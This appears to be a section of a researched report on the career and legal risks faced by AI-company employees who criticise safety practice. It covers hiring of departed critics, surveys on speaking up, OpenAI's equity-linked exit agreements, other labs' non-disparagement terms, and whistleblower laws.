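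Investors could help enforce a blacklist in AI, since some hold stakes in several companies. News organisations reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had asked investors in its latest funding round not to back five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. The request concerned competitors, but a company could also ask its investors to avoid a critic. Charitable funders have ties to the industry too. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports much of the nonprofit work on AI safety, was an early investor in Anthropic. There is no public evidence that he or any other funder has refused to support a critic because of such ties.

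A company can also damage someone's prospects without contacting other employers. When OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026, it said publicly that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The three dispute OpenAI's account. Another AI company might still hesitate to hire them because it has secrets of its own and can't tell who is right. To the applicant, this would feel much like blacklisting, even if no one meant to punish criticism.

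Competition for staff is the strongest force against blacklisting. A company that refuses to hire a skilled researcher to spare a rival embarrassment gives up a valuable employee for a competitor's benefit. A company that wants a reputation for caution may even gain by hiring someone who left a rival over safety. Huamani recalls in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic itself began this way, when its founders quit OpenAI in 2021. Government safety institutes, universities and nonprofit evaluators also need people who know how AI companies work, and may count a record of criticism in an applicant's favour.

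### Where AI critics went next

The later careers of well-known critics give some idea of which of these forces is stronger.

| Critic | Departure | Next work |
|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google, 2020 (she says it fired her; Google said she resigned) | Founded a nonprofit, the Distributed AI Research Institute |
| Margaret Mitchell | Google, dismissed 2021 | Hugging Face, a smaller AI company |
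| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, dismissed 2024 | Founded an investment firm |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, resigned 2024 | Founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, resigned 2024 | Anthropic, within the same month |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, resigned 2026 | Said he was leaving the industry |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | OpenAI, dismissed October 2026 | None reported when they were dismissed |

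None of the first five disappeared from the field. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) shows that Gebru was still arguing publicly against AI companies almost six years after leaving Google. Aschenbrenner's backers included prominent Silicon Valley investors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors as a group shun anyone OpenAI has dismissed.

But only Leike went straight to another of the leading AI companies. He had publicly accused OpenAI of neglecting safety, and he joined a rival that competes partly on its reputation for safety. His case shows that someone who criticises one company can still be hired by another, but not that a company would hire someone who had criticised its own practice or the whole industry's. Coxon told New York City councillors that AI companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to AFP's *'Reckless'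 AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). He had already chosen to leave the industry, so his case isn't evidence of whether its employers would have hired him again.

Three of the nine founded their own organisations. Like the self-employed whistleblowers in Dey and colleagues' sample, they may have preferred independence or doubted that a large company would hire them.

Critics who find new work may still not recover the equity they forfeited. A nonprofit can offer a salary and interesting work, but no equity. A critic who could count on a nonprofit job, but not on one at another AI company, would therefore still face the higher cost of speaking in the earlier worked example. For that to happen, only the few companies that pay in valuable equity would have to refuse to hire critics.

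Everyone in the table was also prominent enough for newspapers to report their departure, and fame helps people raise money and find allies. Little is known about junior evaluators and contractors who objected in a meeting and then looked for another job. If a former manager gave them a lukewarm reference, they may not know it.

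## What technology workers say about promotion and speaking up

Most objections to safety practice never lead to a dismissal or a newspaper story. If they harm the employee at all, it is probably through a weaker performance review and a slower promotion. The decision rule for speaking counts this harm as L. In the earlier example, an objection makes promotion 20 percentage points less likely, but no AI company appears to have published figures that would show whether this is realistic. The evidence comes from interviews and surveys in which technology workers describe what their employers reward and what happened when they objected.

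The three most detailed studies mostly predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. They found interviewees through contacts and those contacts' recommendations. All the interviewees worked on "responsible AI", which at the time mostly meant making systems fair and accountable. Eleven volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs.

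For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25, most of them current or former AI ethics workers at technology companies. Many of the others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The study therefore probably missed some of the people with the most to lose by talking, though it may also have attracted people with a grievance.

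For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed software engineers, not only those working on AI, between May and August 2022. They asked whether the engineers had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They advertised on Twitter, programming sites and channels devoted to software ethics, received 115 responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. People without such concerns had little reason to answer, and Widder and colleagues warn that their results can't show how common any concern is. Only one interviewee was working for a very large technology company at the time.

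### Launches, metrics and performance reviews

At the companies Ali and colleagues describe, product managers controlled the time and money for ethics reviews, and executives set launch dates with investors in mind. Product teams were mostly friendly to ethics staff, but they often asked for a review only after training the model, when fixing a problem could mean missing the launch. Morgan (a pseudonym), a former engineer, said sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company.

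The companies judged teams by a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users. Ali and colleagues conclude that employees risk their promotions if they delay a launch or worsen one of these numbers to pursue an ethical concern. This is a reasonable inference from what people told them, but they did not examine any promotion decisions.

Prevented harm is hard to put into such numbers. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. To see why it is rare, suppose a fix delays a launch at a cost of $2 million and removes a 1% chance of a $500 million accident. The fix is worth $5 million on average, so the company should make it. Afterwards, the record will show a $2 million delay and no accident, and it would most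 likely show the same if the fix had been pointless.

Rakova and colleagues heard similar complaints about performance reviews. People who volunteered for responsible-AI work had trouble fitting it into their evaluations, and some risked their career progression by investigating possible bias in models that were close to release. People in product teams often had to describe their work in terms of clicks or new users. But a few organisations made responsible AI an official, paid part of the job, and some rewarded employees for taking risks for the public good.

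Frequent reorganisations made this worse. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. Ali and colleagues mainly discuss the damage to working relationships, but a manager who has known someone for a month will also find it hard to argue for their promotion, especially if their best work was preventing a problem.

Even if nobody punishes critics, an employee who spends a fifth of their time on work that the review ignores has less to show for the year. This discourages people from doing safety work more than from criticising safety practice, because raising an objection in a meeting takes only a few minutes. But an objection hurts the employee who raises it when it delays a launch that their own and their colleagues' reviews depend on.

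Unlike the companies in these studies, the leading AI companies employ many people specifically to test models for danger. These employees can point to completed tests in their performance reviews, which a volunteer in 2019 could not do. But a manager can still favor an evaluator who finishes on schedule over one who asks for two more weeks.

### What happened to people who objected

In Widder and colleagues' interviews, the outcome of an objection depended heavily on how much of the business it threatened. One engineer reported a possible fault in software that simulated construction cranes. Several well-publicised crane accidents had made everyone nervous, so the company investigated thoroughly and found a data-entry error.

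The same engineer later objected to a feature that rounded off property locations, which could have wrongly denied people flood insurance. He suggested that the software return "maybe" for properties near a boundary. The client refused, and the engineer's manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work. He decided to resign. Another interviewee, who worked at a payday lender, never raised his concern about payday lending because he thought that would amount to asking the founders to close the company.

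An AI researcher who finds a gap in a model's safeguards that can be closed quickly is like the engineer with the crane fault. One who thinks the company should not build the model at all is closer to the man at the payday lender. Studies that count "concerns raised" without recording how much change each one called for will mix these cases together.

Forceful objections sometimes worked. An engineer on hospital software refused to release a rushed update that might endanger patients and told his manager to discipline or dismiss him, and management reconsidered. A worker in the aid sector had a contract that protected him from dismissal, but a director told him that the sector was small and his career in it was "pretty much over". This is a first-hand account of a blacklisting threat, though it does not show that the director carried it out.

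People in the middle of an organisation seem to feel the risk of speaking up most. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous employer, left because he expected to be the one who found a problem just before a launch, and he had no protection and too little seniority to stop it. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, called it "a risky thing to do" to argue loudly for slowing down, because the company's process did not allow for it.

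Several of Widder and colleagues' respondents said savings had made it easier to act, as the economic argument about wealth and dissent would predict. One no longer needed his salary because he had received life insurance money when his father died. Others said children, debts or a work visa had made it harder. Equity calculations don't account for visas, but an immigrant who loses a job may have to find another quickly or leave the country. More surprisingly, some people found it harder to object to a friendly boss. One said working remotely helped because he cared less what his manager thought of him.

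### Fear and futility

Employees in other industries describe much the same pressures. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees and found that most had at some point kept a concern from their superiors. Their most common reason was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers, which could damage relationships they valued. Many also thought speaking up would change nothing.

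*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) similarly says that staff at an AI company might withhold information from an outside reviewer because they fear retaliation or think speaking up would be futile. It cites earlier research for both reasons, and adds that a company's culture can produce a "code of silence".

In the decision rule, fear of a bad review raises L, while the belief that speaking up is futile lowers B, the value of speaking. Suppose an employee would give up $200,000 to have an objection succeed but thinks it has a 10% chance. Speaking is then worth $20,000 to them. Halving the $65,000 cost in the earlier example would not persuade this employee to speak, but raising the chance of success to 40% would. So a company that promises not to retaliate may hear little more criticism if its staff think the release date is already fixed. Ali and colleagues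 cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

A more recent survey had less discouraging results. For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners in August 2024 and January 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 123 saw at least some ethical issues in their employer's software and answered further questions about them.

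| Response among practitioners who saw ethical issues | Share |
|---|---|
| Felt that their employer valued their opinions on the issues | 61% |
| Could rarely or never intervene | 25% |
| Rarely or never gave their views to senior colleagues | 19% |
| Said that giving their views rarely or never influenced the product | 27% |

Most of these people spoke to their superiors, and most thought it made a difference at least some of the time. Those who spoke up more often tended to report more influence (a correlation of 0.585). Success may encourage people to speak again, or people with influence may speak more because they expect others to listen. Either explanation fits the idea that people stay quiet when they think speaking up is futile.

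Of the 22 practitioners who said their employer's top priority for new features was meeting release dates, 14 thought this interfered with ethical considerations. But the group is small, and 57% of those asked said quality was the top priority.

Ali and colleagues found that people from marginalised backgrounds felt most at risk when they spoke up. In Olson and colleagues' survey, however, women were more likely than men to feel that their employer valued their opinions, as were Black respondents compared with white ones. These findings don't necessarily conflict. The two largest groups in the survey were white men in richer countries and Black women in poorer ones, so differences between countries could explain much of the result. The women in Ali and colleagues' study were describing American technology companies or similar ones.

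Olson and colleagues didn't ask how speaking up affected anyone's pay or promotion. They also counted poor access for disabled users and excessive data collection as ethical issues, and a manager may welcome advice on those more readily than a demand to postpone a product.

A 2024 survey of 421 developers, conducted by the research firm RIWI for scholars in Oslo, found more compliance. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool that monitors citizens. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer. The scholars suggested that resisting such work could be "career-limiting", but the developers' willingness to build the feature doesn't by itself show that they were afraid to refuse. Some may have thought the tool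 justified, and all were answering a hypothetical question. Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, told IT Brew that most developers go along with such projects because of high pay and job security. This is one employer's opinion, though it matches the incentives at AI companies.

### Surveys of staff at the leading AI companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, is surveying staff at the leading AI companies, a group none of the other surveys set out to reach. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and where they can take them. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University and plans to publish a report, but as of early December 2026 neither the results nor the number of responses appears to be public.

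To confirm that respondents work at these companies without learning who they are, AIWI asks industry questions that only an insider should be able to answer and looks for contradictory responses. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on its survey page, but also says there that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Employees who are nervous about being identified might quit the survey if they notice this. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but could make it impossible to compare companies.

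The survey will also leave out employees of other AI companies and former employees, who may have left because of the problems it asks about. Among those eligible, the people most afraid of their employer may not respond, while people with complaints may be more likely than others to do so. These biases work in opposite directions, and no one could tell from the number of responses alone which was stronger.

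Some employers don't welcome this kind of research. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an unnamed AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter when AIWI ran a campaign asking the company's employees whether they supported internal channels for whistleblowers.

AIWI has also interviewed current and former insiders. Many employees don't know about, understand or trust their company's internal channels, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. One insider expected subtle and indirect consequences for speaking up rather than dismissal. Slower promotion could be one such consequence, but the insider was only predicting punishment.

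A report commissioned by the US government found that workers at some of the leading AI companies had significant worries about safety (Perrigo 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*), but that finding doesn't explain why people keep such worries to themselves. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations. Milliken and colleagues found a similar fear of looking like a troublemaker in 2003. But "AI workers" can mean anyone from a researcher at OpenAI to someone who installs chatbots for a bank, and their risks differ greatly.

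### Pay and reviews tied to security

If performance reviews discourage criticism by rewarding other things, a company could change what they reward. Microsoft did this in 2024, when it made security a "core priority" in every employee's review. Kathleen Hogan, its chief people officer, told staff in a memo to "speak up" and look for ways to improve security in everything they did, according to GeekWire. Verdict reported in *Microsoft links security accountability to employee promotion according to internal memo* that employees who failed to be proactive could miss promotions and pay rises.

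Microsoft had already announced in May that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on security, according to Personnel Today's *Microsoft links security to employee performance reviews*. Other employees' performance reviews, which usually take place two or three times a year and affect bonuses, would also cover security, but Microsoft did not say how much weight it would carry. If security counts for 5% of a bonus and launching products counts for 50%, an engineer who finds a flaw just before a launch still has a financial reason to delay reporting it.

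The new priority could nevertheless make it safer to speak, because an employee who reports a flaw can now cite it as an achievement. L might even become negative. But when everyone must show a contribution to security, people may look for one that is easy to document. Hogan anticipated this in the memo and warned staff not to treat security as a box-ticking exercise. Tying executives' pay to security could also backfire if security is measured by the number of recorded incidents, because executives would then benefit when fewer people reported them.

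Microsoft later said that 50,000 employees had taken part in its security academy and that every employee now had the security priority in their review, according to Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*. These figures show that the company carried out the policy, but not whether employees reported more flaws or whether those who did had better careers. Because Microsoft applied the change to everyone, there was no similar group of employees to compare them with. Microsoft could have created one by introducing the change in half of its divisions a year before the rest.

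Security work is also easier to reward than warnings of rare disasters, because another engineer can usually confirm that a flaw exists and that a repair has fixed it.

Outsiders know little about how AI companies treat safety work in performance reviews, since the leading companies do not appear to publish their promotion criteria for researchers. They do publish safety frameworks, which set out how they intend to manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored these documents on several parts of risk culture. Nvidia scored highest for building attention to risk into the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers. Its framework also describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early warning signs. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, arguably made the strongest commitments on speak-up culture,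 which was scored separately. These scores may not reflect how companies promote people, since a high-scoring company could still promote mainly for launching products, and a low-scoring one might reward caution without having written it down.

### Whether critics are promoted less

None of these studies shows whether critics receive fewer promotions than comparable colleagues. Employees know whether they were promoted but rarely see why a committee chose someone else. A researcher who is passed over after objecting may blame the objection while the manager blames the quality of the work, and both may be sincere. People who objected and were later promoted may also be underrepresented, because they have less reason to answer a study's advertisement for engineers with ethical concerns.

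Even complete promotion records could make it look as if a company punishes critics when it doesn't. Suppose a company promotes 25% of its product staff each year but only 10% of its safety staff, and treats critics and non-critics on each team exactly alike. If 60% of critics work on safety teams, compared with 10% of everyone else, then 16% of critics are promoted and 23.5% of the others are. The 7.5-point gap arises entirely because more of the critics work on safety teams, where promotion is slower. Slower promotion would still be a reason to avoid safety work, but it would need a different remedy from punishment of critics.

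A comparison of promotion rates could equally miss a real penalty for criticism. Several people told Rakova and colleagues that their organisations listened to their concerns because they were senior. If successful employees feel freer to object, critics might be promoted as often as their colleagues even though objecting hurt their prospects.

A fair test of whether objecting hurts someone's chance of promotion would compare people on the same team, at the same level and with similar past ratings, before and after one of them first objected. Only the company has those records, and it may have no record of objections made in meetings. If objecting cut the yearly chance of promotion from 20% to 15%, researchers would need about 900 critics and 900 similar colleagues to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so a single year of its records would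 probably include too few critics.

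## Exit agreements, company policies and legal protection at AI companies

Outsiders rarely learn why a company passed someone over for promotion, but they can read its exit agreements if former employees keep and share them. Former OpenAI employees did so in May 2024, and the news site Vox published the key documents. OpenAI had used equity that its staff had already earned to obtain a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

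### How OpenAI put vested equity at risk

OpenAI's staff held their equity as units in a holding company, under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). The units vested on the standard four-year schedule, but OpenAI could cancel them even after they had vested, which was unusual.

Anyone who left OpenAI had 60 days to sign a "general release of claims", a promise not to sue the company over anything that had happened up to then. If they didn't sign, OpenAI would reduce their units to zero, backdated to the day they left. Employers often ask for such releases, and someone with no plan to sue gives up little by signing. But OpenAI required a release in a form "acceptable to the Company", and the rules put only three limits on what it could demand, none of them about criticism. OpenAI could therefore add other promises and reject a simpler release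 drafted by the leaver's own lawyer. A new recruit who read the vesting rules closely would have found nothing in them about keeping quiet.

The other promises were in the papers OpenAI (2024) gave people when they resigned. A short termination letter reminded them of the 60-day rule, and a separate document, the General Release, contained these terms among others.

| Paragraph | Term |
|---|---|
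| 1 | The employee keeps their vested units, and OpenAI gives nothing else in return for the signature |
| 10 | The employee keeps the terms secret forever, except from a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family |
| 11 | If OpenAI proves a breach, it can recover the units and its legal costs |
| 12 | The employee keeps OpenAI's confidential information secret, including its "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices" |
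| 14 | The employee makes no disparaging statements about OpenAI, its staff or its investors in a way calculated to harm its reputation, with no end date |
| 24 | The agreement is void unless the employee signs within seven days |

Paragraph 12 covered most of what an insider would know about safety testing. Paragraph 14 made no exception for true statements or for opinions based on public information. Someone who resigned because the tests were too short could therefore have broken the agreement by describing the tests or by calling the company careless.

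Suppose an employee left OpenAI on March 1 and received the release that day. The release lapsed on March 8. If the employee had not signed another version by April 30, OpenAI could treat the vested units as cancelled. An employee who did sign kept the units, but any later criticism gave OpenAI a reason to take them back.

In the earlier worked example, a 10% chance of such a clawback outweighed all the other losses from speaking combined. Former employees are normally freer to speak than current ones because the company can no longer fire or demote them. Under OpenAI's terms, however, they could have as much to lose as current employees, for the rest of their lives.

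Another clause let OpenAI cancel all of a former employee's units if it removed that person from the holding company for "Cause", or because it judged in good faith that their continued membership would harm its interests. Vox described this power as applying to anyone OpenAI dismissed. The clause is narrower, but OpenAI would decide whether it applied.

It is unclear whether the threats would have stood up to a legal challenge. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Since 2022, California has required non-disparagement clauses in exit agreements to state that the employee may still disclose unlawful conduct at work, and OpenAI's release has no such general statement. But an employee would have had to fight the case in private arbitration, pay half the costs and, if they lost, probably pay OpenAI's lawyers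 too. Someone with $5 million in vested equity who put their chance of losing at 20% would still have faced an expected loss of $1 million.

### Deadlines and share sales

Most departing employees signed OpenAI's exit agreement, and emails reviewed by Vox show how the company's representatives used its terms. When one employee asked for another week to review the documents, a representative replied that the company needed a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was warned that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

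One man declined the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" unless he signed. The holding company's rules let its manager, a company controlled by OpenAI, choose who could sell in a tender offer, how much and at what price. Employees could not sell elsewhere without permission, and OpenAI (2025) still treated any transfer without its written consent as void. Without signing, the man would have kept his units but been unable to sell them lawfully until OpenAI allowed it or went public.

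Even former employees who had signed got worse terms than current employees. In at least two tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity and current employees up to $10 million, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). At those limits, a former employee with $12 million of vested equity would have needed six tender offers to sell it all, while a current employee would have needed two. Former employees also typically had to wait months longer to sell.

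OpenAI changed these rules in June 2024. It gave current and former staff the same limit on sales, stopped excluding people who had joined competitors, and promised not to use a clause that let it buy out former employees against their will. But current employees still came first if staff wanted to sell more than investors would buy. The earlier exclusion of people who had joined competitors appears to conflict with what an OpenAI spokesperson told Vox in May, that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work".

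In *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, Goldman (2024) reported that about 400 current and former staff could each sell up to $10 million of stock to SoftBank that December. Former employees were taking part in large numbers within six months of the new rules. It is not clear from the total whether any prominent critics were among them.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

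Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He explained why on the forum LessWrong, in a thread started by simeon_c asking whether charitable funders could compensate him for part of his loss. Kokotajlo wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he had not yet decided what to say and was nervous about press attention. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

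Kokotajlo's vested equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth, and confirmed that he meant $85 given up for every $15 kept. If both figures are right, losing the equity would have left the family with roughly $350,000.

He therefore put a very high value on merely having the option to speak. His expected loss may have been well below $2 million if he doubted that OpenAI would carry out its threat, but he wrote about the equity as if he had already given it up. Some commenters doubted that reimbursing him was the best use of donors' money. One suggested that a lawsuit might do more good. The commenter reasoned that a court ruling against OpenAI could make other former employees more comfortable speaking out, while some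 might never hear about a compensation fund.

Kokotajlo's refusal shows that even a very large sum doesn't silence everyone. Many of the people who signed may have had no criticism to make, while others may have stayed quiet about something important. The secrecy clause prevented outsiders from telling these groups apart. According to the Vox story, which Willison quotes, a former employee would break the agreement even by acknowledging that it existed. Paragraph 10 of the release mentions only its terms, not its existence, but few people with millions of dollars at stake would rely on that difference.

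### OpenAI's explanation and the signed papers

Sam Altman apologised on May 18, 2024, the day after the first story. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

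Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI ever cancelled vested units, so Altman's first claim, that it never did, may be true. But the threat could still have kept dozens of people quiet, because a threat that persuades people to sign never has to be carried out, as in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's economic model of intimidation.

Altman's second claim, that he did not know about the cancellation clause, is harder to assess. On April 10, 2023, he signed the holding company's agreement, which contains both that clause and the company's control over tender offers. His signature shows that he had the chance to know about the clause, but chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, and he may not have read it. Kwon's position is more difficult because he signed the termination letter, a short document that plainly tells departing employees to sign a release if they want to keep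 their vested units. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel vested units "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement", as CNBC (2024) reported. That wording covered Kokotajlo, so he should have kept his equity after all. The company also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and not to enforce existing clauses unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee.

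OpenAI has not published a count of the people it released, and the exception for mutual agreements makes the number uncertain. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) refers to "a majority" of past employees. In a letter to senators that July, OpenAI again excluded mutual agreements, according to NDTV. These agreements are probably most common among senior people with the bargaining power to ask for them, who are also likely to know the most about how executives made decisions.

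The releases also left confidentiality obligations in place. A former employee could now call OpenAI reckless, but still risked a lawsuit for describing the unpublished test results behind that opinion. In July, five senators asked the company to give up other ways of penalising critics, such as barring them from tender offers. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled vested equity, but did not address the senators' request.

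### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers submitted a formal complaint about OpenAI's contracts to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and on July 1 they followed it with a letter to the SEC's chairman, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. An SEC rule prohibits anyone, including a private company, from using a confidentiality agreement to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the agency.

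Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress, quoted the main allegations in a letter to Altman. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses allegedly made no exception for reports to the SEC. Employees allegedly also needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to keep the agreements secret and waive any reward for reporting.

The General Release that Vox published supports some of these allegations better than others. OpenAI allowed signers to give information to any state or federal agency, so the first allegation doesn't fit this version well, though it may fit other contracts. The allegation about rewards fits closely, because signers gave up any money from OpenAI that might result from a government investigation. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1 million, so a $20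 million penalty could bring an award of $2 million to $6 million. Few other payments are large enough to offset an AI employee's possible loss of equity.

In September 2024 the SEC fined seven listed companies, none of them AI developers, a total of more than $3 million for requiring employees to waive whistleblower awards. A fine of that size would be trivial for OpenAI, though an order to change its contracts might not be. The Washington Post reported that the SEC had responded to the OpenAI complaint by July 2024, but no enforcement action over the agreements appears to have become public.

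Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, said that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers (Associated Press, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). In August, Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI how many employees had requested its permission since 2023 to speak to federal authorities, and whether it had agreed. Many refusals would be strong evidence of obstruction, but a low number of requests would be hard to interpret, because employees who believed they needed permission might have been afraid to ask for it.

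### Agreements at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

About six weeks after the first story on OpenAI, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked some employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. In early July 2024, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in a reply that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and wrote that this conflicted with its mission. He said that Anthropic had been removing the terms since June 1, that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

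McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic had never tied these agreements to vested equity. If that is right, its employees faced much less pressure than OpenAI's. An employee who turns down $150,000 in severance pay is no worse off than if the company had offered nothing, whereas an OpenAI employee who refused to sign could lose millions they had already earned. But companies mostly offer severance to people they have asked to leave, who may have more complaints than most employees. Because some of Anthropic's agreements were secret, outsiders also could not know whose praise or silence it had paid for.

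The exception for safety left some doubt about which subjects it covered. A former employee who accused an executive of lying about a product's release date might consider this a safety concern, while the company might not. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher who had moved to Google DeepMind, asked about this and later reported that Anthropic had released him from his entire agreement. In the October 2024 version of its main safety policy, Anthropic promised that no non-disparagement clause it offered would prevent people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

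No comparable set of exit papers from Google DeepMind has become public. Alphabet is publicly traded, so it cannot stop a critic from selling vested shares by excluding them from a tender offer. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain had non-compete agreements that barred them from working for rivals for up to a year, usually on full pay. These agreements make it harder for a researcher to leave in protest and quickly continue the same work elsewhere, though they don't restrict criticism.

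Meta has gone further than OpenAI by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta began arbitration under her 2017 severance agreement, and an arbitrator temporarily barred her from promoting the book. It still became a bestseller, and she testified before a Senate subcommittee in April. The dispute was not mainly about AI safety, but Meta employees considering similar severance agreements can see that the company may enforce them.

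Little is known about exit terms at xAI. In its 2025 risk management framework, the company wrote that employees have whistleblower protections for raising concerns with government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". That would probably not cover a concern about hurried testing of a model that might cause harm in two years.

### Published whistleblowing policies

OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in March 2024, two months before its exit terms became public. The company told senators in July that staff could use the hotline to raise concerns about AI safety. According to Warren and Trahan, it also told them that its employee handbook prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency.

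Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had punished anyone who made one. They also asked whether the handbook or an employee's contract took priority if the two conflicted. The answer matters because a cautious employee who read in the handbook that reporting is safe, and in the contract that they could lose their equity for it, would follow the contract.

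In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared seven AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. The institute noted that OpenAI did so after the press exposed its restrictive agreements. Anthropic had one of the strongest commitments on speak-up culture in the separate 2025 rating of companies' safety frameworks.

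The raters were judging different things, so OpenAI could lead on one measure and Anthropic on the other. When a policy is published, employees and outside lawyers can check it for gaps before anyone needs it. For example, they can see whether it covers contractors or lets an accused executive oversee the investigation. A good unpublished policy could protect staff just as well, but they would have to take more on trust. Neither rating measures how a company treats the people who use its policy. It would be more useful for companies to publish how many reports they receive each year, what share led to a change, and how many of the people who reported still worked there a year later.

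Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers and advocates stronger laws, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals of researchers that October showed the danger of relying on companies' own rules. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Federal law might have guaranteed that protection.

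### Which reports the law protects

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector employees, only separate laws for particular kinds of wrongdoing. AI staff in Europe have different rights. The table lists the main laws and one bill that Congress has not yet passed.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate |
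| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Suspected breaches of any law or regulation | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with power to investigate |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud against shareholders and some related offences | Federal agencies, Congress, managers |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | AI company staff | Substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or breaches of federal law on AI | Federal authorities, Congress, managers |
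| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Employer, authorities and, on certain conditions, the public |
| Public Interest Disclosure Act (UK) | Workers | Danger to health or safety, or breaches of a legal duty | Employer, regulators and, on stricter conditions, the press |

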